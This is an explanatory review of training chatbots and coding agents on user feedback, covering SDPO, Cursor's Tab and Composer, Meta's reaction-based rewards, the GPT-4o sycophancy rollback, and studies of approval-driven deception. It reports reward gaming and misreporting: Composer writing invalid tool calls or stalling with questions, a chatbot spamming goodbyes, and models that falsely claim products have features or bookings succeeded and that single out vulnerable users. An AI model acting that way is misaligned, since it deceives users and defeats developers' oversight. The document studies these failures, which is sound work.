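Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models on the conversations in WildFeedback, without using its preference pairs. About 14,000 conversations had at least one follow-up, which gave about 50,000 triples of history, answer and follow-up. The table gives scores before and after training. IFEval tests whether a model obeys instructions that a program can check, such as word limits, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge:

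| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

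Qwen3-4B gained eight points, while the other models gained between 0.9 and 2.6 points on the same test. The researchers had also tuned the learning rate on Qwen3-4B. That model got slightly worse at difficult maths and coding requests. For the other three models, the changes were small, but almost all were improvements.

Qwen3-8B scored 50.7 on AlpacaEval 2 instead of 51.9 when trained on the same number of WildChat conversations chosen at random rather than for users' reactions. Its score on hard prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. The unfiltered chats therefore neither helped nor harmed the model much.

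When Kleine Buening and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 37.9 to 18.9, IFEval from 81.9 to 73.2 and MMLU-Pro from 58.1 to 51.2. Many of the answers came from GPT-3.5, a weaker model than Qwen3-4B, and users had complained about a lot of them. SDPO avoids this decline because it can make the words of a logged answer less likely.

This comparison rules out imitation as the source of the gains, but it doesn't show that the content of the follow-ups mattered. A better control would pair each answer with a follow-up from another conversation. If the model improved just as much, the content of the users' messages would be irrelevant to the gains. This is worth testing because even meaningless extra text can change a model through self-distillation. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation*, Abdel Sadek,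 Di Gennaro and Yang (2026) greatly changed models' behaviour by replacing feedback with the sentence "I like Owls".

The LLM judges used in AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard may have missed some of the benefit. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' experiment with planted errors, Gemini 3 Flash picked the corrected answer 87.7% of the time when it could fix the error without feedback, but only 72.2% when it needed the feedback. Judges may therefore be worse at recognising improvements that require user feedback.

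### Gains that don't carry over

The earlier version of SDPO seemed to beat ordinary reinforcement learning on coding, but the original experiment had trained and tested on the same problems. Adhinarta and colleagues repeated the experiment with separate training and test problems. On the new problems, SDPO lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 2.5 points and Olmo 3's by 9.9, while ordinary reinforcement learning raised them by 3.7 and 2.6. Training Qwen3-8B on chemistry questions with SDPO raised its chemistry score from 41.3% to 77.7%, but lowered its average score across biology, physics, materials science and tool use by 16.6 points.

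Kleine Buening and colleagues tested their models on benchmarks separate from the training conversations, so the gains can't come from memorised problems. WildChat is also far more varied than a set of chemistry questions. But a developer who applies SDPO to a narrow log, such as a customer-service assistant's, should check that the model hasn't become worse at other tasks.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) found that self-distillation with extra information can make models that reason at length before answering worse at long problems. These models often get the right answer by stopping to reconsider. A model that has already seen the solution doesn't need to reconsider, so training on its probabilities discourages doing so. A user's follow-up usually reveals less than a full solution, which may limit the damage.

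### Personalisation with simulated users

Kleine Buening and colleagues also tested whether SDPO could adapt a model to one person, using a language model to simulate that person. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly text. After 50 replies from this user, the trained model won over 85% of comparisons with its untrained version, and after 200, over 95%. This was about as good as describing the user's taste in the prompt. In another run, the user's preferences reversed after 250 replies, and the model adapted to the new ones. A larger model also learned three compatible preferences in a row, including a dislike of emojis, without losing the earlier ones.

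These simulated users gave ideal feedback because they responded to every answer and were instructed to comment only on the preferences in their profile. Real users often change the subject or say nothing about the answer, so adapting to them would probably take far more than 50 messages. In the summary test, the same model wrote the user's replies and judged the results, and its judgments did not account for whether the summaries were correct.

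### Scores and hindsight in one system

WildReward and SDPO used different models and training prompts, so their gains can't be compared directly. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested similar ideas side by side. After each user message, a judge model rated the previous answer as good, bad or unclear. If the message contained a usable correction, the judge also turned the correction into a short hint. The system then compared the model's token probabilities with and without the hint, as SDPO does with the user's own words.

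Three simulated users shared one model: a student who disliked text that looked written by AI, an assistant who wanted detailed grading, and a teacher who wanted friendly comments. Wang and colleagues counted the sessions until the model's first answer satisfied a user three times in a row. The average was 14.1 sessions with ratings alone, 29.7 with hints alone and 10.3 with both. The model can learn from every rated message, but only some messages contain a hint.

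The users' wishes were also easy to rate. For example, the grading assistant accepted any answer of at least 100 tokens. Hints might do better when a rating can't convey what the user wants, such as leaving out the budget. When each user had a separate model, the combined method needed 15.0 sessions, while two tools that only stored notes about the user, without any training, needed 15.1. For simple preferences like these, notes take fewer resources and are easier to delete.

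Wang and colleagues also found that a hint could change some tokens' probabilities enormously, which made training unstable. They limited each logarithmic difference to between −1 and 1, so the −1.61 for "Hey" would count as −1. In a separate test with tool use, without such a cap, half of the answers hit the length limit, compared with a fifth with one.

### Labels and old answers

WildReward depends on another model to interpret each reaction, and those interpretations are uncertain. When Kongsilp had Qwen3-32B relabel reactions from WildReward's data, it labeled about half of them unclear, even though Peng and colleagues had already removed the neutral ones. Its labels matched the original ones 81% of the time on whether a reaction was positive or negative. A small model that Kongsilp trained on the original labels classified warm thanks for a failed attempt as full praise, with over 90%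 confidence.

SDPO needs no labels, so it is simpler to run. But a developer can read WildReward's labels, find a pattern of mistakes and correct it, as Peng and colleagues did with the refusals. SDPO interprets each reaction inside the model during training, so such mistakes are harder to notice. SDPO also depends on how well the model being trained understands users, which may be why the results differed so much between models.

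WildReward is better suited to old logs than SDPO is. Its reward model can learn from a user's complaint about a GPT-3.5 answer and then score a newer model's answers. SDPO instead adjusts the newer model's probabilities for the words GPT-3.5 wrote. If the newer model would never have opened an email with "Hey", making that word less likely achieves nothing. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that training on logged answers only approximates the proper method. SDPO is best suited to companies that can train a model on users' replies to that model's recent answers.

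### Resistance to bad feedback

Neither method has a built-in way to judge whether a user's request is good. If someone replies to a justified refusal with "stop lecturing me and answer", SDPO will make the words of the refusal less likely. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could exploit this to steer a model over time, and suggest adding principles to the prompt for how the model should treat feedback. They didn't test this, and none of their benchmarks measured whether the trained models still refused harmful requests.

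Removing complaints about refusals, as was done for WildReward, is sensible but may not be enough. Abdel Sadek and colleagues repeatedly trained Qwen3-14B on its own responses to 20 harmful requests, all of which it had initially refused or answered safely. Simulated users accepted the refusals and even praised them. Yet in a separate test, the model's rate of complying with harmful requests rose from 31% to as much as 55% when it trained on answers written without the feedback, as in SDPO, and 64% when it trained on answers written with the feedback in view. A possible explanation is that the feedback slightly changes the first few words of an answer, which strongly affect whether a model refuses, and each round of training enlarges the change.

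The experiment concentrated on a handful of harmful requests, whereas most requests in a real log are harmless. Randomly chosen harmless prompts didn't cause the problem, but specially selected ones did, and mixing random harmless prompts with the harmful ones didn't prevent it. Developers who use SDPO should therefore leave out harmful requests, whatever the user said next, and test the model's refusals after every round of training.

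## Training deployed products on live use

A company can train a model on users' replies to its recent answers only if it keeps putting new versions in front of users. Some companies do this in a loop:

1. They serve the current model and record what users do.
2. They turn that behaviour into rewards, for example a point for each edit a user keeps.
3. They adjust the model so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more likely.
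4. They test the new version and hold it back if it has become worse.
5. They serve the new version and start again.

For one Meta product, each round took about a month. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, needs only a few hours.

### Suggestions that users accept or ignore

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Users label the suggestions for free by accepting or ignoring them. A wrong suggestion breaks their concentration, so the model also has to learn when to show nothing.

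Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain this with a simplified reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

This is positive only when *p* is above 25%, so a model that maximises the reward shows a suggestion only then. The real reward also depends on the size of the suggestion and whether it leads to further ones.

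The new Tab model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accept about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the benefit is fewer interruptions. For example, if users accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions before, they would now see 79, accept about 30 and ignore about 49 instead of 70.

Cursor made these measurements itself and didn't publish the original acceptance rate or a margin of error. Cursor also doesn't compare the new model with a simpler alternative, such as adding a filter to the old one. GitHub's Copilot had such a filter in 2022, which hid suggestions that a small formula scored below 15%.

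### Why the data has to be fresh

Tab's training method estimates how a small change to the model would affect its average reward. The estimate is valid only for the model that made the suggestions, so every update makes the existing data slightly out of date. Suppose users reject a certain kind of edit and an update makes it rare. The old data still contains many of those rejections, and training on them again could make the model avoid similar edits that users want. Cursor therefore spends one and a half to two hours deploying each update and collecting new reactions before making the next one.

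Fast deployment also spreads mistakes quickly. At Tab's volume, a faulty version would handle 25 to 33 million requests in one cycle, and the next version would be trained on users' reactions to its faults. Tests before release catch only the problems they measure. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment*, which describes an open-source version of such a loop, suggests starting with users who opt in to experiments.

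Another way to limit the damage is to leave the shared model unchanged. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (Hao, Mehri and colleagues, 2026) updates only a small set of numbers for each user. These numbers help decide which of the user's stored preferences go into the prompt, so a bad update affects only that person. In tests with simulated users, this method solved about as many tasks as a system that wrote notes after each session, and it required less effort from the users.

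### A new coding agent every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is a model that reads files, runs commands and edits code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that they could release a new version about every five hours. Each cycle turns billions of tokens from live use into rewards and uses them to adjust the whole model. The new version must then pass tests, including one built from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers.

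One team argues for training on live use because a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. But real users' reactions are noisy, and the team found that each update needs a large batch of them even when the data are on-policy.

In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions, Composer 1.5's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often after live training. Users sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and waiting times fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, 1,000 dissatisfied messages would fall to about 969.

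Such a gain would be worthwhile for a large product, but Cursor doesn't give the number of users, the length of the test or a margin of error. Faster answers may explain some of the drop in complaints, and users may keep an edit because they haven't noticed that it's faulty. The most important missing comparison is with a version that received the same amount of extra training in simulated environments.

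Most of the improvement still comes from training on simulated tasks. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes further pretraining on code, followed by reinforcement learning on simulated coding tasks. The finished model scored 61.3 on Cursor's internal test, compared with 36.0 for the open model it started from.

According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, Cursor may train on code, prompts and editor actions only if the user has turned Privacy Mode off. Companies with confidential code have good reason to leave it on, so the live data probably under-represent their work.

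### Two ways around the reward

Composer learned to exploit gaps in its reward. To read a file or run a command, it has to write a tool call, an instruction in a fixed format. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid tool calls, so Composer learned to write invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. Suppose success scores 1 and failure scores −1. On a task that Composer completes 20% of the time, a real attempt scores −0.6 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

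The second problem was harder to see. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Some questions are useful, but this reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking, and the share of answers with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward, but it hasn't published the new formula. Tab's reward also makes it safe to do nothing, but Cursor wanted Tab to stay silent when it was unsure.

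Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in live training because real users object to it, while in a simulation a cheating model gets a higher score. This is true only if users' objections affect the reward, but in the case of the clarifying questions, monitoring revealed the problem. Monitoring also works in simulations. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, a later version was supposed to rebuild a deleted function but recovered part of it from a leftover cache file, and Cursor's monitoring tools caught this too.

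### Predicting "love" reactions

Users of Meta's chatbot can mark an answer with a heart, which Meta calls a "love" reaction, but they do so for only about 0.1% of messages. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) chose this signal because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week later. They trained a reward model to predict the chance that an answer would receive a heart, using a million answers, a tenth of which had received one.

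Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the average predicted score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of love reactions, so a developer could use the score to check a new version before release. But nobody had trained those ten versions to raise the score, and a model trained to raise it may learn to exploit the score's weaknesses.

Han and colleagues next trained three versions of the chatbot. All three were rewarded for helpfulness and safety, with different weights on predicted love. Meta randomly assigned users to a version, and each version answered at least a million prompts. The helpfulness change in this table comes from a separate reward model, not from users:

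| Weight on predicted love | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The largest gain is about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages. The smaller gain has a margin of error from about 1% to 19%. Han and colleagues calculated this range as if every prompt were independent, but one user can send many prompts, so the true range is wider and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

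The farewells are a form of reward gaming. Users often give a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn. But if "bye" only doubles the chance of a heart, the extra farewells explain about two points of the 28% increase. Most of the increase probably came from the more cheerful tone that Han and colleagues observed, especially in role play and companionship.

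This tone doesn't make the answers more accurate, and the reward model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. It also penalised justified refusals, so Han and colleagues relied on the separate safety reward to preserve these refusals. They suggest rewarding predicted love only when an answer is also helpful, but they didn't test this.

### A slower loop at Meta

Meta also lets people chat with AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes eight versions of this service released after its public launch in July 2024. Meta compared each version with the previous one for seven days, usually giving each to 10% of users. Seven of the eight increased both how often people used the service and how much those users engaged with it.

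The exception, version 12, had looked unusually good before release. The reward model preferred its answers to the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on users' conversations, but in only 43.7% on internal ones. After release, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had led the model to produce answers that the reward model could not judge reliably. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the user and internal win rates, as a warning. The rule is sensible, but it is based on one failure and a handful of successes.

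Although Meta had millions of users, it relied mainly on trained annotators for the reward because users' reactions remained noisy even after filtering. It used predictions of whether a user would continue or give a thumbs-up only to help select training examples. Meta's tests are better documented than Cursor's, but they measure engagement, which can rise without users benefiting.

### A rating and a hint from each message

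OpenClaw-RL, the system by Wang and colleagues that combines ratings with hints, can run continuously. The judge model extracts the rating and any hint from the user's latest message while the main model answers the next request. Another program trains the main model in the background, so users don't have to wait for training to finish.

The judge can write several hints for one message, and the system picks the one that changes the model's likely next words least. Hints are meant to change the answer, but those that change the text a lot make training unstable. With a 32-billion-parameter model, the simulated users were satisfied after an average of 12.5 sessions when the system chose hints this way. The average was 15.8 sessions with ratings alone and 16.1 with randomly chosen hints, so random hints gave no improvement over ratings alone.

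OpenClaw-RL updates the model after only 16 samples, while Cursor needs billions of tokens. Wang and colleagues' simulated users had fixed preferences and asked for changes whenever an answer didn't meet them, so 16 samples contained a clear signal. The experiment doesn't show that updates from so few samples would work with real users.

Cursor uses similar hints in Composer 2.5's training. If the agent calls a tool that doesn't exist, the system adds a list of the available tools to the context at that point and trains the model towards the choice it would make with that list. Cursor supplies these hints itself and doesn't take them from users.

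### Learning from purchases

An online shop can observe whether a conversation ends in a sale. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) used logs from a shopping assistant on the Chinese site JD.com. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 6,300 conversations that had led to a purchase. The model ranked the available products, and its reward depended on where it placed the product the customer had bought: 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.5 for third, and 0 for anything below tenth.

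In a second stage, they trained on about 7,400 follow-up messages with a method close to SDPO. A language model first discarded changes of subject and explained what each remaining message revealed about the earlier answer. The table shows how often the model ranked the purchased product first, and how often an LLM judge decided that its new answer resolved the customer's problem:

| Training | Purchased product first | Problem resolved |
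|---|---|---|
| none | 26.8% | 54.7% |
| purchases | 41.1% | 56.8% |
| follow-up messages | 27.8% | 60.1% |
| purchases, then follow-up messages | 42.1% | 60.2% |

Purchases mainly improved the ranking, and follow-up messages mainly improved the answers. This makes sense, because a sale doesn't show what was wrong with an answer.

The test used old logs, so it can't show whether customers would have bought more or been happier. Customers could also choose only from products the old assistant had helped them find, so a better product it never showed them earns no reward. In the first stage, the model learns nothing from customers who left without buying.

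The judge's decisions are doubtful too, partly because the same model had interpreted the customers' feedback for training. In one published example, a customer wanted clothes delivered that day, and the original assistant offered sets that would arrive the next day. The trained model recommended sets from some of the same brands and said they could be delivered within 30 minutes, and the judge counted the problem as resolved. If these were the same sets, the new answer was worse because it made a false promise.

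### One piece of feedback per task

Composer usually gets a reaction within an hour, but Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for several hours between messages as they take on longer tasks. Feedback will then be rarer, although it will apply to finished work. A user who has judged one report is unlikely to read seven more versions of it.

*Agent Learning from Single-Feedback Deployment Experience* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an agent that attempts each of thousands of office and AI research tasks once and gets one score and comment per attempt. A low score shows that the attempt was poor but doesn't give the agent a better one to learn from.

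Their solution is to save a copy of the files before the agent starts. After the feedback arrives, the agent makes seven more attempts in separate copies, so the user's files don't change. The original, untrained model uses the feedback and the first attempt to write a marking scheme, then grades the seven attempts. Training favours the attempts that score above the group's average.

Comparing scores within the group makes some grading errors harmless. If the true scores are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and the grader adds 0.2 to each, the differences stay the same. Tan and colleagues leave the user's own score out of the average because the model grades more generously than the user, so including it would make the first attempt look worse than it was.

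They tested a small model, Gemma4-E4B-IT, on 200 new tasks of each kind. The table gives average scores out of 100:

| Method | Research tasks | Office tasks |
|---|---|---|
| no learning | 21.3 | 40.2 |
| showing the model similar past successes | 24.9 | 45.6 |
| training on the first attempt only | 37.0 | 44.5 |
| training on the seven extra attempts | 41.2 | 46.8 |

The extra attempts helped on both kinds of task, but the model did almost as well on office tasks when simply shown past successes. Neither extra training on the first attempt nor applying SDPO to the same seven attempts closed the gap on research tasks.

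The feedback in this study came from a language model with a detailed marking scheme for each task, a setup that Tan and colleagues call an idealised simplification. In a short test, the method still did better than no training when up to 80% of the feedback was misleading. The method also needs tasks that an agent can safely repeat, such as writing a spreadsheet eight times in separate folders. This excludes tasks like emailing a client, where the agent can't send eight versions to find out which works best.

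## What goes wrong when users' approval is the reward

Cursor could stop Composer's needless questions by changing a faulty reward. A harder problem is when the reward works as intended and users approve of answers that are bad for them.

A user's reaction can reflect three things. Momentary approval is how the user feels about an answer on first reading it. Considered preference is what the user would say after thinking it over and seeing how things turned out. Actual benefit is whether the answer left the user better off, whatever the user believes. The three usually agree, but training on momentary approval can make answers worse by the other two measures.

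In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how the timing of a user's judgment affects training. They trained two copies of a small Llama model to give shopping advice, with a larger model playing the customer and choosing the better of two conversations. The simulated customer judged one copy's conversations as soon as it had decided what to buy, and the other's after learning whether the product met its requirement.

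Two hundred people then each used one of the assistants. They had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the assistant about the products' features. They rated the assistant after deciding, and again after buyers had learned whether the product was suitable. Buyers could then return it. The benefit score is −1 for an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and 1 for the cheapest suitable product:

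| | Trained on immediate judgements | Trained on judgements in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |

The first ratings are practically equal for an assistant that helps customers and one that misleads them, so a company that collected only those ratings could not tell the two apart. In one published example, a model trained on immediate judgements said that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

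Lying pays because an immediate rating depends on what the customer expects. If *s* is a possible state of the world, *U*(*s*) its value to the customer and *b*(*s* | *y*) the probability the customer gives it after reading answer *y*, the rating roughly follows

*V* = Σ *b*(*s* | *y*) × *U*(*s*)

Suppose a television is worth 1 to a customer if it has 8K resolution and −1 if it doesn't, and this one doesn't. If the assistant says so, the customer doesn't buy it and the value is 0. If the assistant falsely claims that it has 8K and leaves the customer 90% sure, the customer expects a value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from buying it, but the actual value is −1. Judging the answer in hindsight replaces the customer's belief with the television's actual resolution, which the assistant's answer can't change.

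*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces the same problem through several kinds of training, because a model trained hard on any stand-in for quality can score higher on it without producing better responses.

### What Claude's users approve of

Liang and colleagues could measure benefit because they had assigned the requirements, but Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, had to infer harm from real conversations. They used a language model to search over 500,000 user-rated Claude conversations for those in which Claude might distort the user's beliefs, make moral judgements for the user or take over personal decisions. All three kinds had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. The pattern held across subjects, so people rating relationship advice more kindly than code, for example, wouldn't fully explain it.

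A smaller group of conversations contained signs that harm had already happened. Ratings were well below average when users had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, for example after sending a message that no longer felt like their own, but above average when users had come to believe something false. The users with false beliefs had no regrets because they hadn't discovered the mistake, so even their considered preference was a poor guide to whether the conversation had benefited them.

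The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated more cautious answers. Serious cases are also rare. In a week of ordinary conversations from December 2025, about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs. But if a model were trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, those ratings would determine its reward even in these cases.

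### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Sycophancy means telling users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

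OpenAI's update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to trust the users. The user trial was very unlikely to catch the problem because it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between answers and usage to measure the same kind of approval that the new training signal rewarded.

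By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. It then promised to:

- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for stopping a launch, even if user tests look good
- give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a version first

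OpenAI still called the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings "often useful" and announced no plan to drop them. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". OpenAI's account of the failed launch is candid, but it is weaker evidence about the cause, because the company reports no experiment that removes the ratings and keeps the other changes.

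### Models that single out a few users

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) reported much worse behaviour in a simulation. The researchers let Llama-3-8B-Instruct talk to simulated users, trained it on the users' ratings and repeated the process. In one setting, the assistant had to book travel with a tool that returned an error the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users wanted support for a harmful plan such as theft or drug use, and the assistant learned to encourage them.

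A model will unsurprisingly learn to give harmful answers if every user rewards them. Williams and colleagues therefore made only 2% of the users in the second setting reward such answers. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving the other 98% sensible advice. Having mostly sensible users didn't protect the rest, because training can teach a model to answer different people differently. The model scored no worse than before on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

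The simulated users followed instructions to reward bad advice, so the experiment shows what training does if such people exist but doesn't measure how common they are. Later work supports parts of the result. Liang and colleagues also found that training on simulated approval produced deception, and that real people regretted following the advice. The GPT-4o update suggests that ratings from real users can make a large product more sycophantic, and Sharma and colleagues found that real users do reward some worrying conversations. None of this work tested whether a model trained on real ratings would single out a small vulnerable group.

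### Praise for harmful answers

Some users know an answer is harmful and like it for that reason. Liu and colleagues ran an automatic toxicity detector on requests from WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. From each log, they took 1,000 requests that had led to praise, 1,000 that had led to complaints and 1,000 chosen at random. In both logs, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others. The researchers read these requests and found that users tended to praise the model for answering ones it should have refused.

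In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the praised answers came when users were trying to get round the model's safety rules and used praise to encourage it to go further. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the clearest and most specific on average, so much of the praise there was probably deserved. The difference in toxicity is small, but praise is so rare in these logs that a few users determined to break the rules can supply a noticeable share of it.

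### Refusals and the users who leave

Users who dislike a refusal can also leave. Kireyev calls this tendency refusal aversion and measured it without an experiment on users. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers one that is almost identical. Comparing what users do next gives an estimate of

E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *T* = 1]

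*T* = 1 means that the model refused the opening request. *Y*(1) is 1 if the user would write again after a refusal and 0 if not, and *Y*(0) is defined the same way for an answer. The result is how much a refusal changed the chance of another message, averaged over the conversations in which the model refused.

Kireyev had enough data for 13 combinations of a model and a log. In seven, a refusal lowered the chance that the user would send another message by between 3 and 17 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023, at 17.4 points, compared with 9.8 points for the January 2024 version. Simply comparing refused and answered requests would often exaggerate the effect. For Koala-13b, the gap was 21 points before adjustment and only 3 after, because people who make risky requests tend to leave early anyway.

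The method can't rule out hidden differences between the requests, and the users of these two research sites include many testers. Still, the finding helps explain why Liu and colleagues found refusals in the same logs no more common before complaints than elsewhere. If most refused users leave without complaining, both results can be true, and people dislike refusals more than the text of the logs suggests.

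If users write less after a refusal, a model rewarded for every further message would learn to refuse less. WildReward similarly favoured harmful answers until its developers corrected 572 complaints. The same reward could teach a model to refuse more if users respond to refusals by writing more, as people seemed to in one GPT-3.5 sample. In that sample, 78% of their non-empty replies repeated or escalated the refused request, so counting those messages as engagement would reward the model for an argument. Kireyev warns against using the method to optimise for engagement alone.

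### Where sycophancy comes from

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them, so preference training teaches the model to agree. Yang, Zehr and colleagues point out in *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) that researchers have rarely checked whether the model was already sycophantic before preference training. They tested three small open models whose developers had published a copy from each stage of training. The table gives the percentage of sycophantic answers on three tests: giving up a correct answer when the user objects, agreeing with the user's opinions, and protecting the user's self-image when giving advice.

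| Test | Model | Pretrained | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | Olmo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | Olmo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Self-image | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
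| | Olmo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Before preference training, the fine-tuned models already had at least 92% of the score they had after it. Olmo 3's biggest rise on opinions since pretraining, 11.7 points, came after preference training, during reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

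Yang and colleagues also looked for the source of sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity in each model that goes with sycophantic answers, and measured how strongly each dataset produced it. Fine-tuning and preference data were about equally sycophantic per example in two of the three models, but there was 7 to 43 times as much fine-tuning data. In all three models, the four most sycophantic datasets were fine-tuning data. Because developers choose the fine-tuning data, Yang and colleagues argue that developers may be more responsible for sycophancy than users' tastes are.

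The usual explanation is wrong about where most of the sycophancy in these models begins, but it may be right that preferences make it worse. The 92% figure makes the later increases look small because the scores are already high, but Tülu 3's rise from 84.8 to 92.0 on opinions removed almost half of the remaining disagreement. In all three models, the preferred answers in the preference data produced more of the sycophantic pattern than the rejected ones.

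Users' preferences could also have shaped the fine-tuning data, since large commercial models that had been through preference training wrote much of it. Yang and colleagues didn't test live ratings. GPT-4o had already been through training when OpenAI added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so an assistant can learn sycophancy from its fine-tuning examples and then more of it from its users.

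Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always sycophancy. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three collections of human preferences. People preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a collection from annotators in five countries. Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who had a point.

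When the user had made an unjustified moral claim, voters in Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, compared with 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The Arena result is worrying because, of the three collections, it is the closest to live feedback, since its voters asked the questions themselves.

Sycophancy can also increase without further training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a one-paragraph profile of an invented user just before that user's message. Unjustified agreement rose in every model, by 7 points on average, while a profile of somebody else made little difference. A profile that helps an assistant write a suitable email may also make it less likely to object to the email's content.

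### Filters and written principles

Removing bad feedback before training is only a partial remedy. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini discard conversations in which the assistant had behaved harmfully, which reduced the harm in some settings. In the booking task, however, the filter removed the false claims of success, and the model learned to steer users away from booking instead. A filter removes only the tricks it detects, so the ones it misses become the best way to earn approval. Mixing in standard safety data, up to three quarters of the total, did little to stop the model encouraging harmful plans, but it improved the model's scores on public safety tests, which a developer could easily mistake for a sign that the problem was fixed.

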